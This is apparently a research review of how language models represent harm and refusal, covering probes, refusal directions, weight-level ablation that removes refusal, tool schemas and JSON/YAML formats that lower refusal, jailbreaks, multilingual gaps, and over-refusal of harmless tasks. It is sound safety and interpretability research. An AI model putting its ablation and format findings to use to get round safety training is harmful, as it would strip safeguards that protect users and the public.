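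Behavior cannot rule out separate stages, because a fault in the second stage can produce the same behavior as a higher threshold or a noisier signal. It also cannot rule out separate routes, because a second route could have any discriminability and any criterion. For the same reason, a difference in refusal between formats is weak evidence for separate routes. The separate-routes hypothesis makes a distinctive prediction only about what happens when researchers disable part of the model, and changing the format leaves every part intact.

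## Probing whether models recognize harm they fail to refuse

Unlike refusal rates, a probe can measure a model's evidence of harm separately from its threshold for refusing. If a model makes a harmful tool call but a probe can still detect from the activations that the request was harmful, then the model had some information about the harm, and the failure wasn't a complete loss of recognition. This fits the view that recognizing harm and refusing are separate stages.

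A weaker signal could produce the same result, because it can lower the refusal rate without lowering a probe's accuracy, which depends on how far apart two groups are relative to their spread. Suppose that in conversation the internal harm score averages 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. With tools, both averages and the standard deviation are half as large. A probe trained on tool prompts would then separate the two groups as well as one trained on conversation. But if the model refuses whenever the score is above 3 in both formats, it refuses 98% of harmful requests in conversation and only 16% with tools.

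### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides the main evidence that models can register harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models trained to follow instructions, both at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. A few fixed tokens between these positions close the user's turn and open the model's reply. The model has processed the full request by the first position, so any difference between the activations at the two positions reflects what it does with the request afterwards.

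The researchers sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They used the activations for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests as two reference clusters, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, both results were reversed. The activations therefore grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt.

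Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. The low similarity is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because a model could represent the same property along different directions at different positions. The first steering test did not distinguish the directions, since adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests.

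To separate recognizing harm from refusing, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a model that judges a request harmful has to give an agreeable answer.

| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after steering with the refusal direction |
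|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly", when added | "No", when added |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No", when subtracted | "No", when added |

The harmful request is the more informative case for the refusal direction. Adding that direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", the answer for a harmless request, whereas a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. When a reader asked about this result, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction seems to work fairly shallowly, by promoting the words that models use to refuse. This also limits the test, because adding the refusal direction to a harmless request might have slightly raised the model's estimate of harm, but the push towards "No" would have hidden the change.

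Two other findings suggest that models can still recognize harm when they fail to refuse. For some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the refusal signal was low but the harm signal was high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

These results support separate stages, but they do not show separate routes for different formats, because the comparison was between two positions in the same conversational prompt. The two stages could exist within a single refusal mechanism for all formats, or within each of two independent mechanisms, one for conversation and one for tool calls.

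### How well the result replicates

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the difference between the two positions in 15 open models. They used the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. For models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that A's internal score is higher for a prompt A refused than for a prompt A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Then

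$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If the score measured only the request, A and B would rank the prompts identically. Because B answered every prompt that A refused, a value of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B, and $\Pi$ would be zero. A positive $\Pi$ means that each model's score follows its own decisions.

The median was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.45 for the models' own probability of opening the reply with a refusal. This confirms the central finding of Zhao and colleagues in a larger set of models, since the signal was nearly independent of each model's decision at the end of the instruction but not at the end of the prompt.

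The harm signal was much less reliable on difficult requests, however, and often failed when refusal did. Zhao and colleagues' detector, built from this signal, identified 75% of persuasively worded harmful requests in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 did better than the detector on reworded requests in all 15 models. They also examined three models' responses to 750 harmful requests with a persuasive justification. Each model answered between 366 and 568 requests that Llama Guard 3 did not flag and the detector missed at both positions.

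*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measures how the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes across layers. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. Qwen-2.5-7B had no peak in similarity in its middle layers, and the cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Harm and refusal might therefore look like one property to a researcher who examined only layer 12 of Llama, but like two at layer 27.

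They then extended the analysis to Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. Harm and refusal were clearly separate in the prompts of Llama and Gemma, but more entangled in those of Mistral and Qwen. The result for Qwen is hard to reconcile with its low cosine similarities in most layers.

Chua and colleagues also derived harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. They found that the two directions were separate in all five model families, though sometimes only weakly. In Llama, their cosine similarity fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, but in Qwen it rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

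The researchers then examined three types of successful jailbreak, using scores measured before the reply began. The first type suppressed the refusal score but left the harm score high, the second suppressed the harm score but left the refusal score high, and the third suppressed both. So a model that gives a harmful answer may not have registered the harm. The second type also counts against the simple rule that a model refuses when its refusal score is high enough, because these models complied despite a high score.

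Once the models began to answer, the harm score rose for all three types, though only moderately for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognize harmful content as they produce it. But they derived this harm direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones, so it may partly reflect the words the model has already written. The score is therefore weak evidence that a model had recognized the harm in time to refuse.

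They also fine-tuned models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful requests. This lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 43% to 9%, while ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 16%. The result fits the idea that the link between recognizing harm and refusing was weak before the training, but the training may have created the link instead.

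### Tool descriptions weaken the refusal signal from chat

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, compared conversation with tool calls, which none of the experiments above did. They used 400 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless version that changed as little as possible. They found directions using 70% of the pairs and tested those directions on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in conversation and 3% when the prompt also contained a role description, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the tools.

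They computed a refusal direction from the conversational prompts as the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last token, then used it to score the same requests in other formats. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Adding the tool descriptions caused the largest fall in all three models. These descriptions were schemas, which list a tool's name, purpose and arguments in nested JSON fields. Pan and colleagues also rewrote the schemas as flattened text. A weather tool, for example, became a line such as `get_weather(city, unit)` followed by short explanations in plain English.

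| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Conversation, padded to the length of a tool prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Tool prompt with schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Tool prompt with flattened text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Tool prompt with schemas of made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Describing the same tools in flattened text restored most of the separation. Replacing the words in the schemas with invented ones had little effect, so the format of the descriptions mattered more than their meaning. Length explained only a small part of the drop in separation. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action, but they did not test this.

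A higher refusal threshold alone could not produce these results. A tool prompt that lowered every request's score equally could not either, because it would keep harmful and harmless requests in the same order and leave the AUROC unchanged. The results therefore suggest a weaker signal, at least along this direction.

To see how schemas weakened the signal, Pan and colleagues averaged the difference in Llama-3.1-8B's activations between schema and flattened-text versions of the same prompts. This "schema direction" pointed away from refusal at every layer for harmful requests. For harmless requests, it pointed away from refusal in the earlier layers but towards it in the later ones, where schemas therefore moved the two groups closer together.

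They then subtracted the schema direction while the model responded to harmful tool requests.

| Steering strength | Refusals | Harmful tool calls | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At strength 4, the intervention turned many harmful calls into refusals while leaving most outputs usable. This is good evidence that the schema direction contributes to the failure. At strength 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but mainly because the model stopped producing usable output. Since the experiment covered only harmful requests, it does not show whether steering restored the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or made it more likely to refuse any request.

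The researchers also tested a remedy in which the model first judges whether a request is safe and, if so, handles it with the normal schemas. The average refusal rate of four models on harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6% when the first step used flattened text, but only to 45.0% when it used schemas. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, refusing more harmful requests with schemas (66.4%) than with flattened text (57.4%), although its overall accuracy across harmful and harmless requests was higher with flattened text.

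### Why the two sets of findings can both be right

Zhao and colleagues found that harm could still be read from a model's activations when refusal failed, whereas Pan and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests became harder to separate when the prompt included tools. These findings are compatible because they concern different directions. Pan and colleagues measured activations at the end of the prompt, where the earlier studies found that activations mostly follow the model's decision. A tool prompt could weaken that signal without affecting the harm signal at the end of the instruction.

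A direction taken from conversation can also miss information that is still present at the same position. When Pan and colleagues derived a new direction from Llama's tool prompts, its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.740 for the direction from conversation. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC can be converted into discriminability:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

The direction from conversation has a discriminability of 2.06 in conversation and 0.91 with tools, while the new direction has 1.37 with tools. Reusing a direction that no longer fitted well therefore accounts for about 40% of the apparent loss (0.46 of 1.15). The remaining 60% suggests a real weakening at this position, although a more flexible probe might recover some of it.

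This calculation does not show which of the two directions affects refusal. If later layers still use the direction from conversation, the information along the new direction may have no effect on refusal. A separate mechanism for tool calls might use the new direction, but a probe cannot show that such a mechanism exists.

Transferring a probe to a new format therefore tests both whether the information is present and whether its direction has stayed the same. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, illustrates the difficulty. The paper points out that developers would need to repair the link between harm and refusal if the model still represents harm, but would need more or better safety data if it does not. It tried to distinguish these cases with a transferred probe but withdrew the result as unreliable.

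### When wording stands in for harm

A harmful request contains the same words whether or not the model refuses it. A probe that responds to words such as "bomb" would therefore still flag requests the model fails to refuse, even if the model never recognized them as harmful. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory report on how such directions develop during training, warns that superficial cues often make probes look better than they are when the test examples resemble the training examples.

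Mishra and colleagues collected 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Some were harmful requests in innocuous language, and others were harmless requests with alarming words. Almost every detector had been nearly perfect on ordinary requests.

| Detector | AUROC on the reworded requests |
|---|---|
| Original harm score at the end of the instruction | 0.62 |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 0.75 |
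| Classifier using a separate model's summary of the text | 0.79 |
| Linear probe at the end of the instruction | 0.81 |

The linear probe and the two text classifiers were trained on the same 4,000 examples. The original harm score used only 200, but increasing this to 4,000 raised its AUROC to just 0.65. The linear probe was barely better than a classifier without access to the model's activations. But the probe had a clear advantage on persuasively worded requests, so wording probably does not explain all of its success.

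One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but the harm score at the end of the instruction flagged it, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and only the score at the end of the prompt flagged it, which seems to reflect Gemma's mistaken refusal.

Zhao and colleagues' steering results are harder to attribute to wording, because changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm while the words stayed the same. Pan and colleagues' minimal rewrites also keep most of the topic and vocabulary constant, but the few words that differ can still reveal the answer.

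If replies are mislabelled, a probe can seem to detect harm that the model missed. A phrase-matching rule had counted 135 replies to harmful requests as answers, but Mishra and colleagues found that only 13 of them gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals in unusual words. A harm signal on such requests is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized harm but failed to refuse.

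### Information that a model represents but misreads

A case outside safety shows how large the gap between a probe and a model's answers can be. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock also compared each base model, which had only been pretrained, with its final version after further training. On short chat messages, probes reached a median discriminability of 1.35, while the final models' own answers ranged from −0.81 to 0.28 with the same plain prompt. A negative value means that human texts looked more AI-written to the model than AI texts did, which a different threshold could not cause.

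A classifier that counted words reached 1.73 on the same messages, so the information was not a sophisticated insight missing from the models' answers. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper articles to the chat messages, it typically ranked them in the wrong order, because features that marked AI writing in one type of text marked human writing in the other. A harm probe that worked in conversation could in principle fail the same way on tool calls.

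Laubrock then used textbook summaries to investigate where training had changed the answers of a model called Apertus. The model's discriminability fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after the first stage of training on example answers. Laubrock replaced some of the trained model's activations halfway through the network with those of the base model. Replacing the activations for the summary left discriminability near zero, at −0.11, but replacing those for the question after it restored discriminability to 0.41. At that depth, training had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question, although the representation of the text also contributed in earlier layers.

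Training can also close such a gap. Probes classified negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", as true or false almost perfectly. Several base models gave answers that did not reflect this information, but the final models' answers did.

In another experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but fell below chance on chat messages. Safety training might similarly teach a model to use its information about harm in one format but not in another. A probe could then find the same information in both formats, even though the model refused in only one.

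## Removing and adding internal directions that affect refusal

Removing a direction from a model's activations could in principle disable one route to refusal and leave another intact, which behavioral comparisons and probes cannot do.

### One direction, then many

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that worked almost like a switch, inducing refusal when added and suppressing it when removed. The removal had little effect on the models' other abilities, according to Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*

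Subtracting a direction at one layer may not remove it for good, because later layers can write it back into the residual stream. Joad and colleagues therefore subtracted it at every layer. Researchers can also edit the model's weights. If $W$ is the matrix through which an attention or MLP layer writes to the stream, they replace it with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W.$$

Because $\hat{r}^{\top}\hat{r} = 1$, the product $\hat{r}^{\top}W'$ is zero, so that layer can no longer write anything along $\hat{r}$.

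Other directions can have the same effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by gradient-based optimization instead of averaging. They found cones of directions, where a cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

of a few basis directions $b_i$. As Ifebi and colleagues explain, a cone is an infinite family of directions that can all control refusal. Finding one direction that works as a switch therefore doesn't show that a model has only one.

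Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that perpendicular directions can interact. Suppose a neuron in a later layer promotes refusal and outputs $\max(0,\, a + b - 3)$, where $a$ and $b$ are a request's scores along two perpendicular directions. If both scores are 2, the output is 1, and removing either direction reduces it to 0. For this request, each direction matters only when the other is present. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, representational independence, which roughly requires that removing one direction leaves a model's scores along the other unchanged in later layers.

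Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that a direction for moral judgments affects refusal in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the model's refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. Yet removing the judgment direction at one layer raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 74%, and no request changed from refusal to compliance. Removing any of five random directions changed nothing. Removing the refusal direction had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the model's moral judgments, so the influence seemed to run only one way.

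The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared had nearly the same effect when added, but part of that similarity may be a ceiling effect. At the strength they reported for Gemma-2-9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Directions that differ at moderate strengths would look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. However, the researchers found a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

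Removing the directions produced larger differences. In Gemma-2-9B, removing any one of the 11 directions eliminated at most 4% of the model's refusals on a common set of harmful requests, except for one direction whose removal eliminated 14%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated 81%. Removing the mixed direction also eliminated 87% of refusals in Qwen-7B and 70% in Llama-3-8B.

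Averaging may help because it keeps what the directions share and partly cancels the rest. If 11 directions had equal length and each pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average would have a similarity of $\sqrt{(1 + 10 \times 0.5)/11} \approx 0.74$ with each of them. Joad and colleagues also say that refusals of safety-related requests collapsed after they removed a safety direction. This is hard to reconcile with their results on the common set, where removing their main safety direction ended only 2% to 14% of refusals.

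They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few features selected from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active across all the kinds of refusal, while a larger set was specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Combinations of these features closely reproduced the original directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97. Distinct refusal directions may therefore be different mixtures of overlapping sets of features, in which case counting directions would overstate the number of mechanisms.

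### Refusals of harmless requests

Models sometimes refuse harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence with alarming content. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether this over-refusal has the same basis as refusal of harmful requests. They compared removing a single global refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B with steering the model differently for each task.

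| Intervention | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| Removing the global direction | 20% | 25% |
| Steering by task | 30% | 0% |

The global direction had the larger effect on refusal of harmful requests, and steering by task had the larger effect on over-refusal. These results appear to meet the crossover condition, and differences in training cannot explain them because they come from one model. But one of the two differences that make up the crossover is only 20% versus 30%. The original dataset contained only 75 refusals of harmful requests and 48 over-refusals, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

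Maskey and colleagues argue that over-refusal depends on the task, whereas refusal of harmful requests follows one general direction. In Llama, the best single direction captured 80% of the variation among the harmful-refusal directions for different tasks, but only 47% among the over-refusal directions. The gap was just 4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma-3-4B, so the contrast may be mostly a property of Llama.

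They also tried to locate over-refusal in individual attention heads. They replaced a head's output on a refused request with its output on a request the model had answered. The most effective heads changed only 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers, and no head changed any of ten refusals of harmful requests. Refusal probably depends on many heads, so these results give little support to the idea that either over-refusal or refusal of harmful requests has a small, self-contained module.

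### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. They can settle on refusal or compliance at any point in that reasoning, while a model without a chain of thought has to do so as it begins its reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. They generated five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain.

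Answers to the same request varied less when the chain of thought was the same, so the outcome was not fully determined before the reasoning began. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome on requests where different chains led to different outcomes. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant with harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in models without a chain of thought. The models' scores on reasoning benchmarks also typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original level. Some refusals might therefore have been lost because the removal damaged the models generally, rather than because it removed a component specific to refusal.

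Reblitz-Richardson had even less success with GPT-OSS-20B. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt eliminated 4% of its refusals, and removing one taken from the last token of its reasoning eliminated none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole chain of thought eliminated 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who scored answers on how specific and convincing they were and so would not have counted incoherent output as compliance. The two studies used different requests and different ways of estimating the directions, and either difference could have affected the results.

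### The same ablation in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

In three models without a chain of thought, Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights at one layer to remove the refusal direction, then measured refusal on harmful requests and accuracy on 48 questions about right and wrong.

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.790 |
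| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.750 | 0.604 |

The ablation ended refusal in OLMo and Qwen and roughly halved it in Llama. Llama's remaining refusals could come from other directions in a cone, from components that took over after the ablation, or from a poor estimate of the direction. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

After the ablation, new probes still identified moral content with 100% accuracy in all three models. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that moral comprehension survived, but probe accuracy is a weak test of damage. It was already at its ceiling before the ablation, so comprehension could have become somewhat worse without lowering it. A new probe can also use any of the thousands of dimensions that the ablation did not remove.

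The questions about right and wrong are a better test because answering them required learned knowledge. After their refusal directions were ablated, OLMo and Qwen answered about as well as after comparable random ablations. Llama's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, or seven questions, while random ablations of the same size left it near 75%. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to affect moral judgment as well as refusal.

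One explanation is that refusal uses different information in different models. The study swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and measured how much of the full swap's effect each part reproduced. In OLMo, swapping 16 directions related to morality reproduced 66% of the effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, a similar swap at an earlier layer reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. If Llama's refusal depends on broad moral information, removing its refusal direction could damage judgment too. However, the difference between judgment and refusal in OLMo is uncertain, because a direct comparison with 42 pairs of requests could not rule out a difference of zero.

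Llama's judgment also began to fail before its refusal did. With the ablation at half strength, Llama answered four fewer of the 48 judgment questions correctly, while its refusal rate stayed at 0.90. OLMo showed the opposite pattern under full ablation, when it refused nothing but its judgment stayed intact. The results form a crossover between two models, because partly ablated Llama did better on refusal and fully ablated OLMo did better on judgment.

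This crossover gives little evidence about whether either model contains separate systems, because the two models were trained differently. Llama's refusal signal could also have weakened while its refusal rate held steady, if the signal was still above the threshold for most requests.

### The double dissociation in *Knowing without Acting*

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) claim in *Knowing without Acting* to have found a "causal double dissociation" between recognizing harm and refusing. They estimated one direction for recognizing harm (recognition) and another for refusing (execution) in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. If the two were independent, changing recognition should not trigger refusal, and changing execution should not affect recognition.

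They first added the recognition direction while the models responded to 100 ambiguous prompts that had innocent interpretations.

| Model | Harmful interpretations before | Harmful interpretations after | Share of those after that led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

Adding the recognition direction made all three models interpret far more of the prompts as harmful. In Llama, only about four of the 100 prompts then led to a refusal, which fits the claim that recognition can occur without refusal. But adding the direction usually triggered refusal in the other two models, for about 69 prompts in Mistral and 90 in Qwen.

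The Llama result also has an ordinary explanation. Half of the prompts asked for a description or a story, and a model can write a grim story without doing anything it should refuse. In the examples Wu and colleagues give, Llama turned descriptive prompts into dark scenes but refused the prompts that asked for instructions.

In a further test, they disabled attention heads that contribute to refusal and then amplified recognition. The models never refused, however strong the amplification. The same thing would happen if recognition normally triggered refusal through those heads, so the result doesn't show that recognition and refusal are independent in an intact model.

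Adding the execution direction raised refusal of harmless requests on one dataset from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. On another dataset, the rates rose to 64% in Llama, 6% in Mistral and 28% in Qwen. Removing the direction raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully from 2–66% to 76–98%, depending on the model and dataset.

The main experiments don't establish that the models could still recognize harmful requests after the execution direction was changed, because Wu and colleagues did not report whether the models still judged those requests to be harmful. The models understood the requests well enough to write relevant harmful answers, but a model can understand a request without representing it as harmful.

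Comparing the two removals casts more doubt on the claim. In two of the three models, removing the recognition direction raised the rate of harmful answers to one set of harmful requests more than removing the execution direction did.

| Model | Harmful answers without intervention | After removing recognition | After removing execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 24% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 98% | 82% |
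| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 94% | 76% |

On a second set, removing the execution direction had the larger effect in all three models. A crossover would require each direction to have the larger effect on its own outcome, with both outcomes measured after both interventions. Wu and colleagues report only one outcome for the execution direction, and the recognition direction sometimes had the larger effect on it, so their results do not show a crossover. Zhao and colleagues came closer in their steering experiments, because they recorded judgments of harm after steering along each direction.

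Even a complete crossover between recognition and execution would support separate stages, not separate routes for different formats.

### One refusal direction across languages

Comparing languages is a more direct test of separate routes. According to Ifebi and colleagues' summary, Wang and colleagues used a dataset covering 14 languages and found that removing a direction computed from English worked almost perfectly at stopping refusals in the other languages, whose own refusal directions were roughly parallel to it. If each language had its own route, removing the English direction should have stopped refusals only in English.

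Refusal rates still differ widely between languages. Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data, such as English and Spanish, and over 70% in languages with much less. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can refuse at very different rates in two settings even when it uses the same refusal direction in both.

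Ifebi and colleagues measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along several refusal directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap along the main direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages. For Llama, it was 2.8 in English and 0.75 elsewhere. In the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Guaraní, it was close to zero. The other directions in the cone separated the two kinds of request poorly outside English and sometimes ranked them in the wrong order.

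They conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests, because their optimization rewarded directions that worked in many languages, which made it more likely to find a main direction that transferred. They also measured separation without removing the directions, so they did not show that the weaker ones have no effect on refusal.

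The transfer found by Wang and colleagues is better evidence because it comes from intervention. It counts strongly against fully separate routes for the languages they tested. Models might still detect harm in Korean and in Spanish with different components that all write to the same refusal direction. Removing that direction would then disable refusal in both languages.

### A direction for JSON and YAML

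*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a draft, compares harmful requests in prose with requests that use the same words in structured formats. Llama-3.1-8B refused substantially less often in JSON, YAML and two similar notations. This might seem to make structured text a better candidate for a separate mechanism, but XML was an exception even though it also puts text into labelled fields.

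The study computed a direction from the average difference between the structured formats and prose. Adding this direction lowered refusal, and larger amounts lowered it further. The direction was largely perpendicular to the usual safety and refusal directions. Steering also reduced refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3 Medium, but while some models then complied, others gave evasive answers.

The experiment shows that adding a format direction can suppress refusal, but this doesn't establish that these models have a second refusal mechanism for structured text. The direction could be interfering with the ordinary mechanism, perhaps by weakening the evidence of harm or by raising the threshold for refusal in a later layer. Either is possible because perpendicular directions can interact.

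Adding a large vector can weaken refusal even if the vector has no special connection to refusal. Before most layers read the residual stream, the model rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a refusal score of 5, which is half its length. Adding a vector of length 10 perpendicular to both the activation and the refusal direction increases the length to $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$. The refusal score is still 5, but that is now 0.35 of the length instead of 0.5, so the score is smaller after rescaling. A larger addition would shrink it further and produce the same steady decline in refusal.

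Researchers can add random directions of the same length to check whether any change of that size would have a similar effect on refusal. They also need to test harmless requests to distinguish a higher threshold for refusing from a poorer ability to recognize harm.

The XML result could be used to test whether the direction causes the gap in ordinary use. If XML moves activations along this direction, as JSON does, but doesn't reduce refusal, that movement isn't enough to explain JSON's lower refusal rate. If XML barely moves activations along it, that would support the direction as the cause. Either way, the XML result makes it unlikely that models have one refusal mechanism for prose and a weaker one for all formally structured text.

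### Safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge

Models also decline requests because they don't know the answer, which gives researchers another way to test whether similar-looking refusals depend on the same components. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched requests. One template asked how to find someone's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because no answer exists, or if the request concerns a real person's private number. Each of these two requests was paired with a similar one that the model should answer.

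The researchers computed one refusal direction for lack of knowledge and another for safety. At the layers where the two were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. Son and colleagues add that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between the two. This is not additional evidence, because the projection follows from the cosine similarity:

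$$\cos\frac{\theta}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}}.$$

A similarity of 0.70 gives 0.92, and a similarity of 0.79 gives 0.95.

Son and colleagues' classifier results suggest a less symmetric relationship between safety refusals and knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues propose that models first commit to refusing and then specify the reason in later layers.

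Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Son and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for safety and lack of knowledge had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 across layers and a maximum of 0.18. Even the maximum is low, so the disagreement can't be explained by comparing an average with a peak. The similarity was also low in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

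The choice of requests might explain it. Son and colleagues closely matched the topics, which included access to personal data and cybersecurity abuse. A question about a fictional person's phone number may look like both a privacy violation and a question with no answer, so their knowledge direction could contain some of the safety signal. But with less closely matched requests, differences in topic could make two directions look more distinct than the refusals themselves are.

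Aaliyan also removed the safety direction. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%, while refusal of questions the model couldn't answer went from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. This is a clear single dissociation within one model. It is also hard to explain as the weakening of a shared mechanism, because the more reliable kind of refusal fell sharply while the less reliable kind did not.

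The reverse case is missing, so the results don't form a double dissociation. Removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe detected missing knowledge with 100% accuracy. The model may have used several directions to detect missing knowledge, or it may not have used the information the probe found.

Still, this experiment is better evidence for partly separate components than low cosine similarity alone, because it shows that a model can lose most of its safety refusals and still decline requests for another reason. Refusals of the same harmful request in two formats need not involve separate components, since the reason for refusing is the same.

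### Why an influential direction is not a module

A direction can have a large effect without belonging to a self-contained part of the model. Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads in OLMo wrote to the refusal direction. The top head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution, and 67 heads were needed to reach 80%. The MLP layers supplied 38% of everything the model wrote to that direction. Removing the direction therefore blocks output from many components, some of which may also have unrelated functions.

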